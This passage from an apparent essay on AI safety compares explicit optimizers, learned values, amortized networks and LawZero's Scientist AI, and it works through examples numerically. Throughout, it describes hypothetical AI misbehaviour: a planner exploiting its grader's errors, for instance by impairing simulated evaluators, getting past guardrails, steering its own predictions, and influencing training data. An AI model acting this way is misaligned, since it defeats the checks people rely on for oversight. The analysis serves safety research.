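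Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, instead argues in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* that the main benefit of a built-in solver is that it gives programmers more access to the learned objective and more control over it. They can train the objective directly toward a goal they want or force it to take a certain form. If the network had also learned the solver, they would first have to find which weights represent the objective. Mikulik says this benefit depends on no further optimization arising in the learned parts. Access to the objective is therefore much less useful if the displacement argument fails, because there may be a second objective that nobody can access.

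The paper itself describes one way to use this access. Designers could train a model to predict the reward and have a built-in solver search for actions with a high predicted reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training would then select for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would have led to the same good behavior. Their example of a lamp, from elsewhere in the paper, shows why this matters. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons behave identically, so training on behavior alone can't separate them. A reward predictor that gave credit at the moment of the press would be ten seconds early, and training would correct it. (One that gave credit for any press ten seconds ago would survive.)

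Direct training doesn't help when the training data can't distinguish the intended objective from another one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. A model that predicts a reward for reaching anything red makes no mistakes in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a built-in solver that correctly maximized the predicted reward would steer the agent to the furniture. The paper acknowledges this and states that the approach does not by itself guarantee alignment.

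This use of a solver is also in tension with the one that performs best. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) constructs a case in which predicting first and optimizing afterwards leads to a bad decision. In a version with small numbers in place of the paper's symbols, a system must choose option A or option B, and the loss for each is the product of two quantities. For A, one quantity, chosen at random, is 10 and the other is 0, so the loss is always 0. For B, both are 4, so the loss is 16. A model that predicts each quantity separately predicts the average, 5, for both of A's quantities, so the optimizer calculates A's loss as 25 and picks B. Training the model through the optimizer, with the final loss as the error signal, leads to the choice of A.

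Dalrymple noted that the result depends on a model that predicts single values and can't represent how quantities vary together. That weakens the case as an argument against prediction in general. But if engineers keep such a model and train it through the optimizer, its outputs have to change from accurate averages, which lead the optimizer to choose B, to whatever numbers make the optimizer choose well.

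The same thing can happen with the thermometer. Suppose its noise variance really is 1, but temperatures have a variance of ⅓ instead of the 1 built into the energy. The right estimate is then a quarter of the reading. A layer that can adjust only v learns v = 3, which gives the right estimate for every reading. But the number labelled "noise variance" is now three times the true value, and an engineer who read it would wrongly conclude that the thermometer was bad. A separate objective is easy to find in the code, but its parts keep their intended meaning only if training favors that meaning.

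### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a more ambitious use for a separate objective. His 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a network has learned a general-purpose search and has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. With good enough tools for reading networks, people could find both and rewire the search to pursue the concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

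If the method worked, people could set the network's objective directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. Choosing a good target would still be an unsolved problem, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Finding the search inside a network that learned its own is also a hard research problem. With a built-in solver, engineers already know where the search is and where its objective goes in, but they still have to express the target in terms of the system's learned concepts.

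The comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* contain a serious objection that also applies to built-in solvers. A system can't examine every possible plan, so it relies on heuristics to decide which ones to consider, and those heuristics may be specific to a goal. One commenter's example is Stockfish, a chess program with a hand-written search. Someone could tell it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning and would be little use for the new goal.

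Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a heuristic for any start and destination. He also argued that people can use the same general ability to find housing for 13 guests at two days' notice or to set a website's moderation policy. The commenter who had pressed him hardest on heuristics eventually accepted that a learned system could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

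The value of a separate objective therefore depends on how much of the optimization it directs. Suppose a network proposes ten plans, each of a quality that only one in a million random plans reaches, and a built-in solver picks the best of the ten. Measured in bits, as in the 2019 model, the network has contributed about 20 bits of optimization and the solver about 3.3. Replacing the objective changes how the system chooses among the ten plans, but a network trained to serve the old goal still proposes all of them.

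## The view that explicit maximization is the more dangerous kind

A built-in solver that chooses the best of ten plans supplies about 3.3 bits of optimization and can do little good or harm. Choosing the best of a billion would supply about 30 bits, and the solver's objective would then determine far more of what the system does. Supporters of built-in solvers count this as control. The alignment researcher Alex Turner sees a danger in it, because the same search can also find plans that score well only because the objective is wrong. In a series of essays in 2022, he argued against building any AI system that maximizes a rating of its own plans. Beren Millidge also thinks run-time optimizers are the more dangerous kind, but because they can depart so far from anything they did before.

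### How a search finds its grader's mistakes

Turner calls whatever rates the plans a grader. The grader can be a trained network, a simulated person or a formula. In LeCun's design, it is the world model and the cost functions together. Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible.

The argument starts from the number of plans. A planner with k possible actions at each of T steps has kᵀ plans to search, which for ten actions and 100 steps is 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody can check a grader on more than a tiny fraction of these, so it will almost certainly be wrong about some of them. Its rating of a plan p is

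G(p) = V(p) + e(p)

where V(p) is the number of diamonds the plan would really produce and e(p) is the grader's error. The search looks for the highest G, and it doesn't matter to the search whether a high G comes from V or from e. Negative errors do limited damage, since they only make the search pass over some good plans. Positive errors attract it.

Suppose the best plan would make 1,000 diamonds, and the grader rates every plan correctly except one, which would make no diamonds but gets a rating of ten million. A perfect search returns that plan. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be overrated. The design therefore depends on a grader with no exploitable error in any plan the search can reach. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90%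 confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the planner.

Turner describes what such errors might look like. If the grader predicts the world 100 years ahead and counts the diamonds, the easiest plan may be one that makes a lot of diamonds exist briefly in that year. If the grader is a group of simulated people who study each plan for 5,000 years, there is probably some long sequence of actions that would impair their judgment and lead them to write down a huge number. The AI doesn't have to break into the grader and change its code in either case. The grader can be a calculation that exists only inside the planner.

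Turner thinks a simpler goal doesn't help much. Anyone can tell whether a dog has been petted, but a search over every plan in the real world could still find one that gets a top rating for dog-petting without involving a dog. One critic doubted that open-ended tasks make this problem any worse if the grader only rates imagined plans. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended world, which makes it harder to grade every possibility correctly.

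One possible fix is for the system to accept any plan rated above some threshold instead of the highest-rated one, but many bad plans may clear the threshold too. The system could also pick at random from the better plans in some ordinary distribution, but then somebody has to find a distribution in which most of the better plans are actually good. A statistical fix would be to discount very high ratings because they are probably mistakes. That works if the discount is right, but a wide enough search will look for places where it is wrong. Turner also doesn't expect much from making the grader smarter as the planner gets smarter. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but it may not be when the search has selected the plan for its effect on the checker.

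The argument has limits, some of which Turner concedes. A grader can't be exploited if it gives 1 to a single exact plan, such as sitting in a particular chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. The argument is about plans that people couldn't have specified themselves. It is also weak when the system has only a few possible actions, as with a factory robot that can only choose among three speeds and so has no bizarre plan to find.

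The conclusion that any error is fatal also assumes a nearly perfect search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, treats exploitation as a matter of likelihood. It considers a main AI system supervised by a "helper" model. The main system would be more likely to exploit the helper if it is being optimized for the helper's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including the computing power available for finding an exploit. On this account, a planner that minimizes guardrail costs is more likely to exploit its guardrails because they are part of what it optimizes, but a weak planner might still be safe in practice.

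### Values that shape which plans come up

Turner's alternative starts with a story about a mother whose child has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she raises a child who cares only about doing things she would rate as working hard and behaving well, while in the other, the child cares about working hard and behaving well.

The two children behave alike at first. Then the child who wants high ratings gets better at predicting them. Perhaps the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings than they should, and the child starts spending time near the gym. If this child became superintelligent, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted would make his model of his mother return "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who values hard work might become just as clever,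 but he would have no reason to look for the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

Turner uses "values" to mean learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Valuing candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, one of which makes a hungry person pursue any half-formed plan that would lead to candy. A person who lost a few of these tendencies would still like candy. The person's head contains no number representing candy that a search could maximize, so Turner considers talk of maximizing such a value a category mistake.

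These influences also affect which plans a person thinks of. Turner describes the hard-working child arriving at school and finding his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class, feels uncomfortable, and walks off to ask someone about a homework problem. He doesn't compare all possible plans, and he never considers the ones that would fool him. A reflective agent might also predict that generating every plan and taking the highest-rated one would lead it to choose a plan that fools it, which would give it a good reason not to use that method.

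Turner thinks the danger arises when an agent's main or only goal is to find a plan that it rates highly. He doesn't object to planning, or even to rating plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is doing nothing dangerous.

One way to put numbers on this is to let the system trade a plan's rating against how unusual the plan is. Let the prior be the distribution of plans that the system would ordinarily come up with, and let q be the distribution it actually chooses from. If q maximizes

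[average of G under q] − KL(q ‖ prior)

then q(p) is proportional to prior(p) × e^(G(p)). This has the same form as the evidence bound in the thermometer problem. Suppose nearly all ordinary plans have a rating of 5, and one plan in a million fools the grader into giving 10. A pure maximizer always picks the plan that fools the grader, whereas q picks it about once in 6,700 tries. But if the fooling plan gets a 30, q picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Learned habits of thought protect against moderate errors in the grader, and a large enough error overwhelms them.

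### Learned values can be wrong too

Turner's story assumes that the mother gave her child the right values. The safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why she wouldn't end up with a child whose values are slightly wrong, say one who values difficult work for its own sake, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. An AI trained to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. If the trainers once reward a plan that produced convincing pictures of diamonds, the AI may come to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz.

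Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A student who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will probably both do well at school. That seems right for small differences in emphasis, but quartz is a different target, and an AI with that target would pursue it as hard as a planner pursues a faulty rating. Steven Byrnes similarly argued that an AI that has misunderstood diamonds makes no mistake by its own standards. The system therefore looks free of internal conflict, even though the AI is in conflict with the people who built it.

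Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the discussion, argued that a grader still adds a problem. Training must make a ratings-maximizing system pursue the ratings, and the grader must also withstand everything the system can come up with, whereas a system with values needs only the right values. Shah answered that both approaches depend on telling good plans from plans that merely look good, because trainers have to reward the right behavior to instill a value. If trainers could reliably tell them apart, they would also have a reliable grader.

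Shah admitted that this was loose. An evaluation method 80% of the way to a solution might be good enough for instilling values, whereas a grader exposed to a powerful search might have to be more than 99% of the way there. Much of Turner's case depends on this gap, which is plausible because people in training grade what an agent actually did, while a run-time search tests the grader on anything the search can reach, including plans that no agent would have tried. The gap probably narrows as the agents in training get better at producing work that looks good to a grader. By the end of the exchange, Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, though he still favored values.

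A sketch of Turner's alternative in code makes the contrast with graders less clear. The program starts from a plan to do nothing, gets five possible changes from a learned model, keeps a change if a component called the diamond shard rates the result higher, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah said this looked like a standard planner with a grader. Turner answered that the difference was in the model that proposes the changes. A model rewarded in training for making diamonds will tend to suggest better ways of making them, while one rewarded for high ratings may well suggest studying the grader. That difference is real, but it comes from how the model was trained. The sketch still has a separate solver and a separate score, so it is a case of explicit optimization.

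Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, ignore how suspicious a plan looks, and are applied to an enormous range of possibilities. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion learned patterns and average the results. A few bad patterns would then harm it about as little as a few missing tendencies harm Turner's values. Turner later attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that he meant systems that mainly or only optimize the grader's output. This narrower argument still covers LeCun's design, whose planner optimizes only the total cost.

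Other critics doubted that giving up strong search was practical. One pointed out that nobody yet had an algorithm that could safely replace planning. Another, Wei Dai, worried that an AI that searches less would lose out to competitors that search more. He also noted that people think in roughly the way Turner recommends and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied to the concern about competition that an exhaustive search wastes effort defending the grader against plans that a sensible agent would never consider.

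### Staying close to the training data

In the post for Conjecture, Millidge argues that a direct optimizer, such as a tree search, can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior if it has enough computing power. His comparison of direct and amortized optimizers doesn't depend on a faulty grader. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power to find moves nobody has ever played. A purely amortized program would need training on millions of games, and its play in a new position depends on how well its network generalizes from them.

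Extra computing power deepens a direct optimizer's search, but it only makes an amortized system better at predicting the solutions in its training data. Millidge concludes that more computing power should make an amortized system safer, as long as the data don't give significant probability to unsafe outcomes. The main risk would then be misgeneralization, in which the network makes a dangerous action more likely than the data warrant.

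Suppose a company trains a network to imitate the operators of a chemical plant, who disabled a safety alarm in one of every 1,000 decisions. A perfect imitator would disable it at the same rate. If no operator ever disabled the alarm, better imitation would make the network less likely to do so. But a planner told to maximize output may disable the alarm whenever its model predicts that this would increase output, regardless of what the operators did.

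The condition is hard to meet for systems that learn by trial and error, because they produce much of their own training data. A reader of the Conjecture post pointed out that people would use extra computing power to let such an agent gather more experience. While exploring, the agent could then find the same harmful solutions as a direct optimizer, and removing them from the data might be as hard as keeping them out of a search. Maximization can also move easily between use and training, as another reader's comparison shows. Given a reward model, a network trained to score answers, developers can have a language model write many answers and return the highest-scoring one, or they can train the language model to give high-scoring answers directly. The second system doesn't search when it is used, but its behavior still comes from optimizing a score that may be faulty.

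Another objection was that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". If people had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent AI should behave, they could train a network to copy that behavior, but nobody has that dataset. Millidge accepts a version of this limit. A language model trained on text up to 2022 can't produce a real textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. Its best prediction is what people in 2022 would write if they tried to imagine one. Staying close to the data makes the model predictable but also prevents it from producing much that is new, which gives developers a reason to add search.

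Millidge thinks future systems will probably be mainly amortized with some direct optimization, and in a later exchange with Turner he attributed most of the danger to the direct part. Turner doubted that such systems would be built, since direct optimization hadn't worked at scale. AlphaZero, a board-game program known for its tree search, played extremely well even with the search turned off.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about learned systems than it seems. Millidge concedes that people would overestimate the safety of an amortized network with a direct optimizer inside it. He thought a powerful optimizer would be hard to fit into the networks of the time, which passed each input through a fixed number of layers and had no loops. He added that this might change with new architectures, and that an optimizer could also form across many passes if a model can write notes to itself.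 Looped transformers weaken the architectural obstacle, and language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer can use that text as notes.

One reader noticed that Millidge's definition of a direct optimizer is almost the same as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned internal optimizer. A network that has learned to search is therefore in the same category as tree search in Millidge's comparison. It can depart from its past behavior in the same way, and its objective is harder to find. Millidge's argument is a reason to prefer a trained network to an explicit solver only if the network hasn't learned to search.

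## The view that an evidence-based objective is safe where an outcome-based one is not

Turner and Millidge think the danger lies in how a system arrives at its output. Yoshua Bengio thinks what the objective scores matters more. The thermometer energy scores how well a guess fits an existing reading, which the guess cannot change. A robot planner's cost function scores the state of the world after the robot has acted. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system that would be rewarded in training only for fitting the evidence. He argues that such training would give the system no incentive to influence the world.

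### Where unwanted goals come from

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes most worries about misaligned AI to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. The paper traces this agency to the two usual stages of training. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and it can pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the effect its answers have on the people who rate them. Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil", as he recalled in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

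Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem. Bengio's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, trained to make as many correct predictions as possible over its whole future. A false answer today might increase that total if it led people to give the oracle more computing power or made the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a smaller example. A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the prediction come true. In both cases, accuracy has become an outcome because the forecaster can influence the events that determine its score. LawZero wants to score predictions only against records that already exist when training starts.

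### What the Predictor computes

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The target for this estimate is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. This is the thermometer problem on an enormous scale. The prior and the data determine the right answer to every query before anyone trains a network, and nobody's preferences about the future enter into it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior without any strategy behind its answers. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

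Software sorts the training data into two forms. Most text becomes a "communication act", a record that some source said something at a certain time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results are entered as facts. A page by the Flat Earth Society is therefore evidence that the society claimed the Earth is flat. When the Predictor learns to explain that record, it has to include the truth of the claim as one of the hidden variables, so it must also assign a probability to the Earth being flat. Users later phrase their questions in the factual form, which should give them an estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

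The Predictor can answer in a single pass or use a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help explain the answer. Suppose the question is whether a new compound is toxic, and the Explainer proposes that the compound blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%, and puts the chance of toxicity at 90% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. When there are many proposed statements, the system estimates the average by random sampling.

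Anyone can read the averaging rule and the rules for releasing an answer in the code. Training supplies everything those rules work on, including the three probabilities in the example and the idea of asking about that enzyme. An average over learned proposals can therefore miss explanations that the Explainer never suggests. The training objective, J, is also explicit. It is zero if Q equals Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. But the running system never evaluates J, and it never computes Pₙ because that would take far too much computation. In Amos's terms, the Predictor is amortized. LeCun's planner calculates its guardrail costs afresh for each plan, whereas the Predictor's honesty depends on the weights that training produced.

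### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected consequences of people using its answers. This rule applies to both the objective and the choice between saved versions of the network. For example, a developer who released three versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often would break it.

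The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalizes forecasts that differ from the posterior, regardless of whether the consequences are good or bad. Developers can include later events in a larger dataset for the next training run, but not in the current dataset.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, based on symmetry. If we swap possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely and leave the past unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. In their example, a point on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the Predictor has published, as long as that probability is between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in this range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the point without being wrong.

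If a Predictor treats left and right symmetrically and gives "right" a 70% chance at position 3, it must give "left" a 70% chance at position −3. It can't steer the point toward 5 from both positions, because that would mean favoring "right" at both. It can still steer toward 0, since swapping left and right leaves that behavior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

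The requirement applies to the training process, and a network partway through training may still make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues call it a strong requirement that is hard to test from a system's behavior. They argue that rewarding preferred futures would break the symmetry, but they leave exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule about rewards for future work.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

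A guardrail checks the Predictor's answers before the user sees them. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with the answer and without it, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the guardrail withholds the prediction.

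The same network supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm, so the guardrail fails if the network consistently underrates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. (An increase from a 1% chance to a 2% chance adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.) They calculate these chances from the posterior Pₙ, so the definition leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal.

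Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all the networks that training could start from into narrow bands by their value of J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. Training makes some networks more likely than others, and C_bad limits how many times larger this can make the dangerous fraction within any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous network is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit.

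Suppose, using invented values, that R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹ instead, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on the sizes of both factors, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

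They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail missed the danger in 100 turns of conversation with each of them, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given miss, and the misses were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. As for C_bad, training never rewards danger as such, so it could favor dangerous networks only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward.

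The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one network in a million, within some band, has a single flaw that makes it underrate every harm of this type, R_shell is at least 10⁻⁶, however many misses the harm requires. Neural networks use much of the same internal machinery for different queries, so one shared flaw seems far more likely than 10,000 separate ones. According to an appendix to the paper, the estimate can similarly break down if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

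Bengio offered a simpler intuition to 80,000 Hours, asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical one can do little harm because it can't do anything useful. But R_shell is the worst case over all the bands, including those where every network predicts as well as a fully trained one, and almost no random starting point falls into those bands. We therefore can't infer from typical random networks what fraction of the accurate ones would be dangerous.

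### Inner optimizers and other assumptions

One objection is that training could produce an optimizer inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whether the errors come from an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation error, or too much weight on hypotheses that contain scheming agents. To cause the harm, errors from any source would have to form the same coordinated pattern, and the theorem already includes any network with that pattern among the dangerous ones.

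They also expect the Explainer to help, because the objective penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. An inner optimizer would then either show up in the explanations or cause errors that raise the loss. They concede that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in language, and that this part of the problem remains unsolved.

The theorem covers inner optimizers, but they are also the best reason to doubt that its two factors are small. An inner optimizer is a compact mechanism that could produce thousands of coordinated errors. If internal search also improves predictions, training would tend to favor networks that contain it, and C_bad could be large if many of those networks were dangerous. Consequence-invariant training removes the direct reward for steering the world, but it does not settle how often steering would arise as a by-product of something else.

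The proofs establish that the posterior itself has the required symmetry, and that the bound follows if some finite C_bad exists. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad and R_shell are small but do not prove it. They also assume that the factual form of a question keeps its meaning in subjects such as psychology, where the data contain few verified facts. The paper lists requirements for sorting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also need to assume that even a perfect posterior would stay within the limit over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious harm.

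LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes a formal case that depends on assumptions, rather than an absolute guarantee. Experiments could count against this case by finding many dangerous Predictors within one narrow band, which would mean that R_shell is not small. Finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a search can easily miss something rare.

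### When success counts as evidence

Even if the Predictor turns out as LawZero hopes, the general claim that evidence-based objectives are safe has a problem, because the same mathematics that fits an estimate to a thermometer reading can also produce a planner. Sergey Levine set out this approach, called control as inference, in a 2018 tutorial.

Let a be a plan, and let the prior p(a) be the probability that the system would ordinarily choose it. Add a yes-or-no variable S, for success, with

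p(S = yes | a) = e^(r(a))

where r(a) is the plan's reward, shifted so that it is never above zero. Better plans make success more probable. Now treat success as something already observed, like the thermometer reading, and infer which plan led to it. The evidence bound is

log p(S = yes) ≥ [average of log p(S = yes | a) under q] − KL(q ‖ prior)

and since log p(S = yes | a) is just r(a), the right-hand side equals

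[average of r(a) under q] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The evidence bound here is expected reward minus the penalty for unusual plans from the discussion of Turner's graders, so raising it means looking for plans with a high reward. The best q is again proportional to p(a) × e^(r(a)).

The robot with the kitchen knife could finish in 60 seconds by waiting or in 10 by reaching past the person. Suppose it ordinarily reaches past once in 1,000 times, and let r be minus the time in seconds divided by 10. Given success, the posterior probability that it reached past is about 13%. Dividing by 5 instead makes success depend more strongly on speed and raises the probability to about 96%. A robot that acts on the second posterior will usually reach past the person, although its designers only asked it to infer a cause.

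Chance events need one more step. If someone is known to have become rich, a lottery ticket looks like a better plan than it was, because the inference also assumes good luck. The remedy is to let q change only the choice of actions, and to keep the true probabilities of what follows from them. The terms for the world's behavior then cancel, and the bound over a sequence of states s and actions a becomes

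average under q of Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − KL(q(aₜ | sₜ) ‖ p(aₜ))]

Reinforcement learning researchers use objectives of this form to train agents.

LawZero can answer that success is not evidence, because nobody has observed it. The dataset Dₙ contains only things that happened, so the Predictor's training cannot treat an unobserved success as evidence. This is a good answer for training, but when the Predictor is used, a query's context can contain any statement, including that a goal was achieved.

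Bengio plans to build agents in roughly this way. He told 80,000 Hours that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and derive a policy from the answers. The 2026 paper puts any such agency into a "scaffold" of ordinary code that people can inspect, and the guardrail checks what it does. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and a deployment layer compares the predicted effects with safety thresholds. It treats the Predictor as one component of a system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

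An agent that looks for actions with a high predicted chance of success is searching against a learned grader. Bengio accepts that a policy trained separately to get past a guardrail could find the guardrail's mistakes, and he calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless". He would instead train the policy and the guardrail as one network, and keep the policy from optimizing hard where the guardrail is uncertain. This works only to the extent that the network is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong.

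### Predictions that change what they predict

A Predictor with no agent attached can still affect the world if people believe it. Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters follow the forecast. Suppose that publishing a high chance of victory for candidate A gives A a 99% chance of winning, while publishing a low one gives A a 20% chance. Forecasts of 99% and 20% would then each be correct if published.

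Bengio and colleagues express this as a fixed point,

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks something the system brings about, as opposed to something it merely observes. The evidence can't settle which fixed point to publish. A system trained on how its forecasts turn out would not be neutral between them. If its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, the expected penalty is 0.06 for publishing 99% and 0.50 for publishing 20%. Training would favor the forecast that makes A win, simply because the result is then easier to predict.

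There may also be no correct forecast. If any forecast above 50% makes A's supporters stay home and cuts A's chance of winning to 20%, while any other forecast raises it to 80%, every forecast the system could publish is wrong.

LawZero's solution is to have the Predictor answer only conditional questions, such as what would happen if the system published 99%. Each has one answer. The scaffold then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by written and audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error, which in the last example is 50%, wrong by 30 points, or it can withhold the forecast.

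Written criteria let people inspect the decision, which is much better than leaving it to an unknown preference inside a network. But whoever writes the criteria for the election forecast helps choose the winner, and a criterion such as "lowest predicted chance of harm" scores effects on the world. The evidence-based objective doesn't determine what to publish, so an outcome-based rule has to. Withholding a forecast isn't always neutral either. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

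### Objections from outside LawZero

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the proposal, argues that an honest answer can be dangerous. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might truthfully list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The Predictor in the 2026 paper returns only probabilities, so the steps have to come from elsewhere, but a simple program could propose thousands of plans and keep the one the Predictor rates most likely to succeed. Safety would then depend on the guardrail detecting what is wrong with the plan.

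Another objection in the same critique is that a system probably can't learn what causes what without acting. Two things that occur together may have a common cause, and watching them more often won't reveal it. One commenter replied that a few assumptions help a lot, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio replied in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. Scientific papers contain many such records, so the strong form of the objection seems wrong. A weaker form is that an AI that chooses its own experiments will learn faster. Bengio would let an agent built on the Predictor choose informative experiments, under a guardrail, but this again adds a planner that the theorem doesn't cover.

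Lauro Langosco raised a more general objection, about training on fixed data rather than LawZero in particular. A sufficiently capable system might work out how to influence its data on the first attempt, without practicing during training. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current training run gives no reward for influencing later data. But a network that aims to explain one fixed dataset and a network that aims for low prediction error in general could behave identically in training. Only the second has a reason to interfere with the world after release, and training that never rewards interference could still produce it.

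Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, notes that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. The mathematical guarantees require training a Predictor from scratch, which at the scale of the leading models would cost far more than LawZero has. In the short term, Bengio plans to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model. He thinks this would probably be safe enough to be useful, but it would have none of the guarantees.

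## Does a fixed score stay reliable under strong optimization?

LeCun's guardrail costs, Turner's graders and the guardrail that Bengio plans to fine-tune are all fixed functions that will be wrong about some inputs. An error does no harm until the system acts on it. How often the system acts on an error depends on how many candidates it considers, how it chooses among them, and how large the error is.

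### One error in 10,000

Suppose every candidate is really worth 0. The score gets this right except for one candidate in 10,000, which receives a 10 by mistake.

A maximizer returns an error whenever its pool contains one. For n candidates drawn at random, it does so with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 1% for 100 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. A system that picks uniformly at random returns an error only 0.01% of the time.

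Sampling in proportion to e^score, as MCMC does if the energy is minus the score, falls somewhere in between. Among 10,000 candidates, the mistaken one has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the other 9,999 have a weight of 1 each, so the sampler returns the mistaken one about 69% of the time. A system could also choose uniformly from the top-scoring 1%. Those 100 candidates include the mistaken one, so the system returns it 1% of the time.

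| Way of choosing | Error of 5 | Error of 10 | Error of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Uniform choice from the top 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sampling in proportion to e^score | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| Best of 100,000 candidates | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The e^score sampler is almost as safe as choosing from the top 1% when the error is 5, but as bad as the maximizer when the error is 20. The switch comes at about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, where the error is large enough to offset its rarity. Engineers can raise this threshold by dividing every score by 2 before sampling, which turns an error of 10 into an error of 5. But that also halves the score differences that reflect real quality, so the sampler chooses good candidates less reliably.

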